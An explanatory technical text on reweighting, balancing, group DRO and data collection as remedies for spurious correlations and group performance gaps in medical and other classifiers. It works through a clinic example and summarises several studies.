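If a model should not rely on chest drains, its developers can try to make drains useless as a guide to the diagnosis in the training data. They don't need new patients for this. They can give more influence to patients with unusual combinations, such as healthy people who have a drain, and less to the others. For an attribute A (a drain, or a demographic group) and a label Y, the usual weight is

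w = P(A)·P(Y) / P(A,Y)

The numerator is how often a combination would occur if attribute and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it does occur. A combination that occurs half as often as expected therefore gets a weight of 2. This is joint balancing, and it makes A and Y independent in the weighted data. Developers can also resample patients in proportion to w, or discard patients from the over-represented combinations. Whichever way they do it, the scans within each combination stay as they were, so the balanced distribution Q is

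Q(X,Y,A) = P(X | Y,A)·P(Y)·P(A)

### Balancing groups, labels or both

The clinic in the two-story example had 4,000 patients from each of groups A and B. Its records listed 20% of group A and 10% of group B as sick, or 15% overall. Sick members of group A made up 10% of the records. If group and disease were unrelated, they would make up 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%, so reweighting gives each of them a weight of 7.5/10 = 0.75. The same calculation gives weights of 1.5 for sick members of group B, 1.06 for healthy members of group A, and 0.94 for healthy members of group B. After reweighting, each group has the equivalent of 600 sick and 3,400 healthy patients.

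Other schemes also go by the name of balancing, and they have different effects on a model that can recognise the group:

| What the weights equalise | Prevalence in A and B | Risk with the finding in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% and 10% | 50% and 31% |
| The sizes of the two groups | 20% and 10% | 50% and 31% |
| The numbers of sick and healthy patients | 59% and 39% | 85% and 72% |
| Joint balancing | 15% and 15% | 41% and 41% |
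| All four combinations of group and label | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% |

Balancing the groups alone changes nothing here, because they were already the same size. Even if they weren't, it wouldn't change the risk within each group, because every member of a group gets the same weight. Balancing the labels alone keeps the link between group and disease and makes the groups unequal, giving group A 57% of the total weight. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when balancing one variable makes the other less balanced. Equalising all four combinations of group and label breaks the link, but it also raises the overall prevalence to 50%, so the clinic would have to recalibrate the scores before comparing them with a threshold.

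Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not fix the weights in advance. It looks for the model f whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(X),Y) | group g]

During training, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss. These groups are usually combinations of attribute and label, such as sick patients in demographic group A. If a clinic defined its groups only as A and B, the weights could not change the ratio of sick to healthy patients within either group.

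### The clinic after joint balancing

If the disease really is rarer in group B, the original risks of 50% and 31% were correct. Joint balancing then understates the risk in group A by nine percentage points and overstates it in group B by ten. The doctors order a biopsy when the estimated risk is above 40%, so everyone with the finding now gets one, including patients in group B, whose true risk is 31%.

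If sick members of group B are missing from the records, the correct risk is 50% in both groups. Joint balancing gives both groups the average recorded prevalence of 15%, when the true prevalence in both is 20%, so the estimated risk becomes 41% in both. This corrects about half of the error for group B but introduces an error for group A, whose figure was already right. The doctors would order the right biopsies, but only because 41% is above their threshold. With a threshold of 45%, balancing would end biopsies for group A without starting them for group B.

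Joint balancing therefore assumes that, in the target setting, group and label are unrelated and the label is as common as in the training data. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, instead estimate the correlation between group and label in the data the model will face, resample the training data to match it, and then apply an existing fairness algorithm. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and fairness more than removing the correlation before applying such an algorithm.

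If the disease is truly rarer in group B, matching the target would leave the clinic's records unchanged. If the records are missing sick patients from group B, it would weight the group's sick members by 2 and its healthy members by 0.89, which gives the correct risk of 50%. But the method needs a sample of groups and labels from the target setting, and a new sample from the same clinic would be missing the same patients.

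### A strong default on standard tests

Much of the support for balancing comes from datasets with a known shortcut. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared simple balancing with more complicated methods on four such datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments (a set of online comments) and MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and its shortcut is words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions.

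The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of attribute and label, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting all combinations equally | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Discarding data until all are equal | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

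Ordinary training did much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because Idrissi and colleagues started from pretrained networks and chose their settings by worst-group accuracy.

Discarding data to equalise the four combinations in Waterbirds leaves only 224 of the 4,795 photographs, yet training on those 224 produced the highest score in its column. Idrissi and colleagues recommended trying this method first because it is fast and holds up well over long training.

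Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut affects few examples, and removing it by discarding data loses a lot of useful text. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing works best when a spurious correlation dominates the data.

They also found that knowing the attribute mattered most for choosing a model's settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues later found a substitute that requires no attribute information. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst label lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average.

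The broader comparison by Yang and colleagues covered 20 methods and 12 datasets. In the main results, the methods had no attribute information and could balance only the labels. The methods still improved worst-group accuracy where the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare label. On CheXpert, for example, resampling raised it from 41.7% to 74.3%. The methods helped little where the main problem was a rare attribute.

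Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to go with lower worst-case precision. In a screening programme, low precision means many people the model flags are healthy. All of these tests treat the correlation as something to remove, so they are weak evidence about groups whose risks really differ.

### When balancing gives a robust model

Schrouff and colleagues set out conditions under which joint balancing should succeed. They divide the input into the signal for the label (X_Z), the group features (X_A) and an entangled part that depends on both the label and the group. Two conditions on the balanced distribution Q are sufficient:

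- **The signal is enough:** E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | X_Z]. Once a model knows X_Z, nothing else in the input helps it predict the label.
- **The signal looks the same in every group:** X_Z ⊥ A | Y under Q. Sick patients in one group have the same distribution of X_Z as sick patients in the other, and likewise for healthy patients.

If both hold, the best model for the balanced data will have the same average loss however strong the link between group and label becomes. Everything else has to stay fixed, so the possible target settings have the form

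P′(X,Y,A) = P(X | Y,A)·P′(A | Y)·P(Y)

Schrouff and colleagues call this model both "risk-invariant" and "optimal" across these settings, but "optimal" is too strong. Although the model has the lowest worst-case loss, a model that uses the group will predict better if the link between group and label persists. The clinic satisfies both conditions, and balancing gives everyone with the finding the same estimated risk of 41%. But if the disease remains rarer in group B, estimates of 50% for group A and 31% for group B are more accurate.

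The formula also keeps P(Y) fixed. In the missing-patients example, the true prevalence is 20% but the recorded prevalence is 15%, so a balanced model can treat the groups alike and still understate everyone's risk.

Differences in how a disease looks across groups usually violate the conditions. If tissue density changes how a tumour looks, the same shadow may indicate a different probability of a tumour in men and women, even after balancing. No choice of joint balancing weights can remove this difference, because they all leave P(X | Y,A) unchanged.

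### Four causal graphs

To test the theory, Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks with different causal structures. Three used images of handwritten digits with a red or blue strip at the top, and the model had to predict whether the digit was below five. In the fourth, the model had to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The researchers added a meaningless suffix to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", and made the suffix correlate with the rating.

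They trained a model on jointly balanced data for each task, then tested it on data where the added cues were unrelated to the label.

| Structure | Accuracy on balanced data like the training data | Accuracy without the link | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the signal, cue is purely spurious | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Text causes the label, cue is purely spurious | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
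| A second cue also correlates with the label | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cue and signal are entangled | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The digits with a purely spurious cue satisfy both conditions. Before balancing, 95% of low digits and 10% of high digits had a red strip. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst combination of digit group and colour from 0.38 to 0.84. A simple classifier could no longer recover the colour from the model's features, so the model had apparently stopped encoding it.

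In the review task, the text is a cause of the rating, which breaks the second condition. Balancing made the model much more robust, raising accuracy on the worst combination from 0.09 to 0.40, but Schrouff and colleagues found that the balanced model was not the best possible. Its accuracy was well below the 0.66 of a model trained on data where only the labels were balanced. That comparison is not quite fair, since the second model could still use the suffix, and its accuracy fell to 0.56 once the suffix stopped being informative. Their later experiments, which added a penalty during training, give better evidence that balancing reduces accuracy on this task.

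In the third structure, a green cross appeared on the left or right of the image. The cross correlated with the label, but the weights accounted only for the colour, so the model learned to rely on the cross. Something similar would happen if developers balanced pneumothorax data by sex without removing the link between drains and disease.

In the entangled task, the strip had one colour if the digit was low and the attribute A was 0, and the other colour in the three remaining cases. Suppose blue marks the single case. Even with label and attribute perfectly balanced, all blue strips appear with low digits and two-thirds of red strips appear with high digits, so colour still helps predict the label. In the test data, colour depended on A alone, so high digits appeared with blue strips for the first time. A model that had learned "blue means low" would misclassify all of these digits, which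 fits the accuracy of 0.00. If it got about 90% of the other three combinations right, its overall accuracy would be close to the 0.67 in the table.

A developer can compare the first two columns to see whether reweighting has left some other route from the group or cue to the prediction. It has if accuracy is much lower on data from a setting without the link than on balanced data. But data from a setting without the link is seldom available outside an experiment.

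### Blond hair, and balancing combined with a penalty

Schrouff and colleagues then trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where the full causal graph is unknown, and tested them on balanced data.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst combination | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Balanced data | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
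| Original data with a penalty | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled accuracy on the worst combination, but that accuracy was still 17 points below the overall figure. A pretrained network should have helped if poor features caused this gap, but it narrowed the gap only a little. Adding a penalty for predictions that differed by sex among people with the same hair colour almost removed the equalized-odds gap but made accuracy on the worst combination very low. This pattern was expected if another factor was linked to both sex and hair colour, though no single attribute in the dataset stood out as that factor. The diagnosis is tentative because the test set had only 400 images and scores varied considerably between training runs.

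Penalties of this kind are a common form of regularisation, an extra term that discourages a model from learning certain solutions. Combining a penalty with balancing can make one of them less effective, although developers might expect the two to work better together.

For example, in a made-up version of the review task, half of the reviews in each of two groups are well written. Readers in group 1 mark 90% of the well-written reviews and 50% of the poorly written ones as helpful, while readers in group 0 mark 50% and 10%. Quality is unrelated to group in the original data, so a penalty that makes predictions independent of group lets the model use quality freely.

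Joint balancing makes helpful and unhelpful reviews equally common in both groups. This requires giving extra weight to unhelpful reviews in group 1, which are mostly poorly written, and to helpful reviews in group 0, which are mostly well written. Well-written reviews then make up about 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. Quality is now correlated with group, so the same penalty pushes the model away from using it.

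The Amazon experiment showed the same pattern. On the original data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy stable regardless of how the suffix and rating were linked. On balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less stable, and it was lower overall.

Adding a penalty to balanced training markedly improved accuracy on the worst combination with the entangled digits, but reduced it to chance with the green cross, probably because the model came to rely on the cross alone. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that developers should consult the causal graph before balancing, rather than balance by default.

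### Who bears the cost when the difference is real

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the effects of joint balancing when groups differ in prevalence and every label is correct. They simulated populations of 10,000 people in which one group made up either 20% or 50% of the total. Its prevalence was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, compared with 10% in the other group. They repeated each condition 3,000 times, training six kinds of classifier with and without the weights and testing them on people outside the training data.

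The weights narrowed the gaps between groups. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the difference in false negative rates fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three quarters of this reduction occurred because the classifier missed more sick people in the minority. For logistic regression, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Across the six classifiers, the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points.

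Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the shift in errors from the majority to the minority. By these figures, in a population of 10,000 with 2,000 minority members, reweighting would make the model miss about 16 more sick people in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, leaving the total almost unchanged.

Ionescu and colleagues explain the effect with a formula. For a well-specified logistic regression that includes the group, joint balancing adds this amount to the log-odds of everyone in group a:

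logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | A=a)

Here logit p means log(p/(1−p)). In the clinic, the formula gives −0.35 for group A and +0.46 for group B, which moves group A's risk from 50% to 41% and group B's from 31% to 41%.

The formula also explains why small groups are affected more. The overall prevalence is closer to that of the larger group, so balancing changes the smaller group's prevalence more. If group A made up only 20% of the clinic's patients, the overall prevalence would be 12%, and balancing would give everyone with the finding a risk of 35%, which is below the doctors' threshold. The doctors would stop ordering biopsies for group A and still order none for group B. If the disease is rarer in group B, they would miss every sick member of group A. If sick members of group B are missing from the records, they would miss the sick in both groups, whereas the original model would have caught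 80% of the sick in group A.

The weights don't always narrow the gap either. In one condition, the decision tree had almost equal false negative rates before reweighting and a 4.3-point gap afterwards.

Ionescu and colleagues say their results should not count as an argument against fairness interventions in general. If the labels undercount a group's cases, raising its predicted risk may correct an error. Their example is postpartum depression in the United States, where women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment. Reweighting may partly repair the data if these women's recorded prevalence is low for that reason, but it will cause more missed cases if their true prevalence is higher and the records are accurate. A developer can tell which to expect only from information about screening.

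In the simulations, the classifiers received the group as an input, and no other input was related to it. In a real scan, many features reveal the group, so the downsides could be larger or smaller. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each group may be a better way to equalise false negative rates, but they did not test this.

### Balancing on the wrong attribute

Developers often balance training data on the attribute that showed a gap, for example by sex if a model is less accurate for one sex. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using a setting based on the chest drain case. They selected CheXpert X-rays so that images with a pacemaker usually showed effusion and images without one usually showed healthy lungs. This pattern held for 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data,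 pacemakers had no link with effusion.

They built similar datasets from digits, faces and online comments, and applied group DRO, resampling and two other methods with up to 15 definitions of the subgroups. Some definitions improved AUC by more than 0.07 over ordinary training, while others reduced it by up to 0.08. Subgroups that combined the spurious attribute with the label, such as pacemaker and effusion, worked well. Subgroups based on the second attribute, such as sex, lowered AUC in most experiments, even though this attribute had the larger gap in the training population.

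Half of the patients of each sex had effusion, so all four combinations of sex and label were already equally common, and balancing by sex and label did not remove the pacemaker shortcut. Balancing by pacemaker and label removed most of the difference between the training and test distributions, and balancing by pacemaker, sex and label together removed all of it. For group DRO and resampling, the remaining difference predicted performance well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value.

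Fairness followed the same pattern. The table shows accuracy for groups defined by the second attribute, averaged over the two reweighting methods.

| Subgroups used for balancing | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Second attribute only | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Both attributes and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

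The best way to narrow a gap between men and women may thus be to balance an attribute other than sex. Splitting useful subgroups more finely did no harm, and mislabelling the spurious attribute in up to 10% of examples made little difference. A developer who is unsure which attribute matters can therefore use several to define the subgroups, as long as every combination has enough examples.

But Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the gap because they had created it. They studied only spurious correlations, and say the results may not extend to groups that differ in how the disease looks or how doctors label it. Using randomly chosen subgroups usually led to worse performance than ordinary training. They therefore advise against using these methods when developers have no idea whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem.

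### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

The clinic's model used only one finding, so it could not separate the sick from the healthy, and any change in the weights changed its predictions. A large network, however, can often memorise every training image. Once it classifies them all correctly with high confidence, the loss on each is close to zero, so doubling or halving an image's weight makes little difference.

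Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded if the network could separate the training data. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. They considered this unsatisfactory because nobody knows how strong the penalty should be to produce the intended weighting.

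Theory explains why the effect of reweighting fades in simple linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty gradually approaches the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. Changing an example's weight doesn't move the example, so the final boundary stays the same. Discarding examples changes the boundary if it removes some of the nearest ones.

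Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar contrast in deep networks between reweighting and discarding data, two methods with the same aim. Without early stopping and with only a weak penalty on large parameters, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for discarding data.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined the early phase of training more closely, using labels of unequal frequency rather than demographic groups. They trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With re-weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

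In a simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number measuring its prominence in the labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, this number is about √R times larger for the common classes, so with a tenfold imbalance the rare distinctions take roughly three times as long to learn. Weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning speeds approximately equal. Training with or without these weights eventually reaches the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

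Weights may lose their effect in large networks because of the loss function rather than the network's size. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the usual loss functions, which shrink exponentially as a model becomes more confident. They show that weights keep their effect in large models when the loss shrinks more slowly, and support this with experiments on neural networks.

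Developers can also train the feature extractor as usual, then retrain only the last layer on weighted or balanced data. This layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less able to memorise the examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights in this setting. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the last layer substantially improved worst-group accuracy on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or rare labels. Where the main problem was a rare attribute, balancing the last layer didn't help, and balancing the data for the feature extractor brought a small gain.

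## When more data from a group helps

Besides reweighting existing examples, developers often respond to a performance gap by collecting more examples from the group that fares worse. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error into three parts, and more examples mainly reduce one of them.

### Bias, variance and noise

A researcher could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients, and combine the models' predictions for each new patient by vote.

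- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same inputs.
- **Bias** is the error that arises because the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction. The word has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because a single model differs from the majority vote.

A group's error is the sum of the three, so the gap between two groups is

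gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need weights, some of them negative, because a model that departs from a wrong majority vote is right. The contributions in this made-up example already include the weights:

| Part | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Share of the gap | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5% | 8% | 3 points | Measuring something new about each person |
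| Bias | 1% | 4% | 3 points | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 9% | 7 points | More examples |
| Total | 8% | 21% | 13 points | |

Unlimited data would still leave a gap of six points, unless the developers also used the data to fit a more flexible model.

In the earlier example of a risk factor that was more common in group 1, the gap came entirely from noise, so data from more patients would not narrow it. A blood test that showed which people with the risk factor would stay healthy would improve accuracy in both groups, but more in group 1.

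Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible classifier is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore train on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow. The second, δ, is the floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower.

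The researchers tested this by using census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data, that gap would still be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates would be about 8. The model trained on the available data already had a false positive gap of about 8 points (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more records would apparently not narrow it. High incomes are more common among the men in these data, which could explain part of the gap.

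In a second task, predicting the ratings in book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Women were the less represented group, and the curves suggested that more reviews of their books might remove the gap entirely.

### A scaling law for each group

A group can also benefit from other groups' data. *Representation Matters* adds this to the learning curve by giving each group g two terms that shrink:

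error in group g ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. A large σ means the group needs examples of its own, while a large τ means examples from any group will help.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, including 1,000 from group B and 1,000 from group C. The disease looks the same in group B as in most patients, so B's error depends on the total number of scans, n, and is 5 + 500/√n per cent. The disease looks different in group C, so C's error depends on the number of scans from that group, n_C, and is 5 + 500/√n_C per cent. The hospital can afford 1,000 more scans.

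| Source of the new scans | Error in group B | Error in group C |
|---|---|---|
| No new scans | 10.0% | 20.8% |
| Group B | 9.8% | 20.8% |
| Group C | 9.8% | 16.2% |

Group B gains equally little from either purchase. Group C gains more than four points, but only when the hospital buys scans from Group C. The two groups are equally rare in the data, so the hospital could not have decided which scans to buy by counting how many it had from each group. How far apart the groups are inside a model may give a hint.

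If the exponent p is the same for every group, the allocation that minimises average error over the whole population gives each group a share proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With equal σ and p = ½, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. Over-sampling a small group can therefore be the best policy even for a developer who cares only about overall accuracy. If σ is zero, the formula assigns the group no examples at all, but the law applies only above some minimum group size. In the experiments, leaving one group almost entirely out of the training data sharply raised the overall error on two image tasks.

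The fitted constants differed widely between datasets. One task was to decide whether a photograph showed something that travels by air or land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Almost all of the improvement came from a group's own examples, as one might expect, since a model learns little about birds from pictures of planes. For book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more. For skin lesions, images of older patients helped with younger ones, but images of younger patients helped little with older ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group, errors rose in every group because the classifiers could no longer learn from the other groups' data.

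A developer could in principle fit the law to a small pilot sample and use it to decide how much data to collect from each group. *Representation Matters* tests this with 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres. On average, the allocations chosen this way gave a lower error on the genre with the higher error than either equal shares or population shares did. But they varied greatly with the pilot sample. Across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

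### More records from the same source

Both methods assume that the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in the labels from their analysis. They also define noise, bias and variance relative to the test data. If a shortcut works in those data, the best possible predictor uses it, and a model that learns the shortcut counts as having no bias.

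In the example of the clinic with two possible histories, the clinic estimates from its records that the risk for group B patients with the finding is 31%, with a margin of error of about three points. Ten times as many records from the same clinic would reduce the margin to about one point. But if sick members of group B are missing from the records, the estimate would still be wrong, and the clinic would be more confident in it.

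The same applies to chest drains. At a hospital where most pneumothorax patients already have a drain, more X-rays of women with the condition will mostly show women with drains. To weaken the shortcut, the hospital would need to seek out X-rays taken before treatment.

### A second hospital can bring a new shortcut

Adding records from another hospital may break a shortcut that holds only at the first, but it can also create one. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained X-ray models on one hospital's data, then retrained them with a second hospital's data added. They used four public datasets and nine labels, which gave 108 combinations. They tested each model on both hospitals, so the added data came from one of the places where the model had to work. They divided patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and measured accuracy on the group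 where it was lowest.

Accuracy on the worst group fell in 47 of the 108 cases, or 43%. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of X-rays fixed, it fell in 51%.

They attribute this to diseases being much more common in some of the datasets than in others. Pneumothorax appears in 9.25% of the CheXpert images and 0.31% of those from PadChest. When the two datasets are combined, any trace of the hospital in an image helps to predict the disease, although it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are sick. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of an X-ray contains enough of a trace for a network to identify which of the four sources the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

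Compton and colleagues tested whether the diagnostic models used these traces by checking which groups of patients the models became more or less accurate on. A model that relies on which hospital a patient came from should improve on sick patients from the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients from the other, and get worse on everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. Adding data also tended to do more harm when the disease was rarer in the new hospital than in the original one.

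Equalising prevalence by discarding X-rays improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital's data had hurt, but in 12 of those 45, training on one hospital's data would still have been better. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital's data had helped, the same balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

Whether the shortcut matters depends on where the model will be used. If it will serve only these two hospitals and disease prevalence at each stays the same, using the hospital as a predictor can improve average accuracy. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which pooling data from two hospitals improved it. But the model will be less accurate for patients who are unusual for their hospital, such as someone with pneumothorax where it is rare.

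The four datasets were not demographic groups, but targeted data collection could turn a difference between hospitals into one between groups. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from group B, of whom 20% are sick. To improve its model for them, it adds 9,000 group B patients from a screening programme in which 2% are sick, which brings the combined prevalence in group B to 3.8%. If a finding is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, a model that can identify the group but not the source would now estimate a 14% risk for group B patients with the finding, although the correct figure for the hospital's own patients is still 50%.

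### The data addition dilemma

A new source adds examples but may also move the training data away from the target setting. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off with intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. Their models predicted which patients would die. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

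To choose between sources, they trained a classifier to distinguish one hospital's records from another's. The more easily it could distinguish them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and racial make-up did not significantly predict the drop in performance.

At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding similar hospitals did not reliably help the patient group with the lowest accuracy. At hospital 443, doing so cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 33 points to 5, but at hospital 199 it widened the gap from 20 points to 45 and lowered the worst group's accuracy from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small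 samples are the cause. In a group of four patients, one extra mistake would be enough to lower accuracy from 75% to 50%.

*Representation Matters* reports a similar case with skin images. Of 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out removed over 40% of the training data but raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Any visual feature unique to that study would have perfectly predicted a benign lesion in the training data, which could explain the result, but so could the change in the proportion of malignant lesions.

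### Choosing sources for a particular group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether developers can choose extra data to help a particular racial group. They again used 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive care patients each. At each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400, then repeated the training with one of these additions:

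- 1,000 patients from another hospital
- 1,000 more patients from the same hospital, as a control
- only the members of one racial group from another hospital, up to 1,000 people

They used logistic regression, a model built from decision trees, and a neural network for sequences, each with five-fold cross-validation.

Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At hospital 458, adding records from any other hospital improved logistic regression's accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but records from nearly every other hospital reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more data from the same hospital helped on the whole, but it sometimes lowered a group's accuracy and was often not the best choice.

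Tan and colleagues then tested three plausible rules for choosing a source: take the one with the highest proportion of the target group, the most members of that group, or the members of that group most similar to those at the test hospital. For logistic regression, none of the three quantities significantly predicted the change in the group's accuracy. With the neural network, all three did for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

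*Mean discrepancy* did better. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that does. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 4%, the discrepancy is six points. At least 6% of the predictions must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 94%. Among minority patients, adding data tended to raise accuracy when it reduced the discrepancy.

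This is more useful for diagnosis than for planning. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a large discrepancy necessarily lowers accuracy. But a small discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy, since a model could predict the outcome for the right number of people and still choose the wrong ones. To apply the rule, developers also need labelled data from patients in the target group and a model trained with each candidate source, so they must already have the data they are deciding whether to acquire.

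The study also compared choosing data with calibrating a finished model's scores. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the sources that turned out best, middling and worst.

| Added source | Calibrated | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
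| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining good data with calibration generally works best and also improves the worst outcomes. Their figures support the claim about the worst outcomes only for white patients. With the worst source, calibration increased the loss for Black patients and nearly quadrupled it for "Other" patients. They calibrated on 200 patients drawn from the same mix as the training data. Most patients at most of these hospitals are white, so the adjustment probably suited white patients best.

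They also argue that choosing the right source matters more than calibration, because the best source without calibration usually beat the worst source with calibration. But this compares the best result of one method with the worst of the other, and a developer would not know in advance which source was best.

Small groups make all of these results uncertain. Hospital 458 has 132 "Other" patients among 2,456, or about 21 in a test set of 400, so one prediction changes their accuracy by about five points. Averaging over five splits reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. In a second dataset, where the models predicted deaths in a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered one group's accuracy by 4.2 points and raised another's by 1.6. But only 746 admissions were urgent, including 17 of Black patients and 12 of Asian patients.

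### Better information about the same people

Sometimes the most useful new data are additional variables about people already in the dataset. In the census task, Chen and colleagues looked for the kinds of people for whom the gap between women and men was largest. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help. Adding more women described by the same variables would not provide that detail.

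When the labels are wrong, the equivalent remedy is to relabel the data. If doctors have missed many of a group's cases, having specialists re-examine some of the existing scans would be more useful than buying thousands of new ones labelled by the same doctors.

### When under-served groups need more data

Collecting more data from under-served groups can help, and skin diagnosis is a good example. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli et al., 2021) tested three existing models on biopsied skin lesions, using 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin. One model, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Its AUC was 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, which is no better than guessing.

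Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to make models robust, including group DRO, and the gap remained. They concluded that the training images were the problem. The test was imperfect because the training images had no skin-tone labels, so they had to use each image's source instead. Still, no weighting scheme can add images of diseases on dark skin that the dataset lacks.

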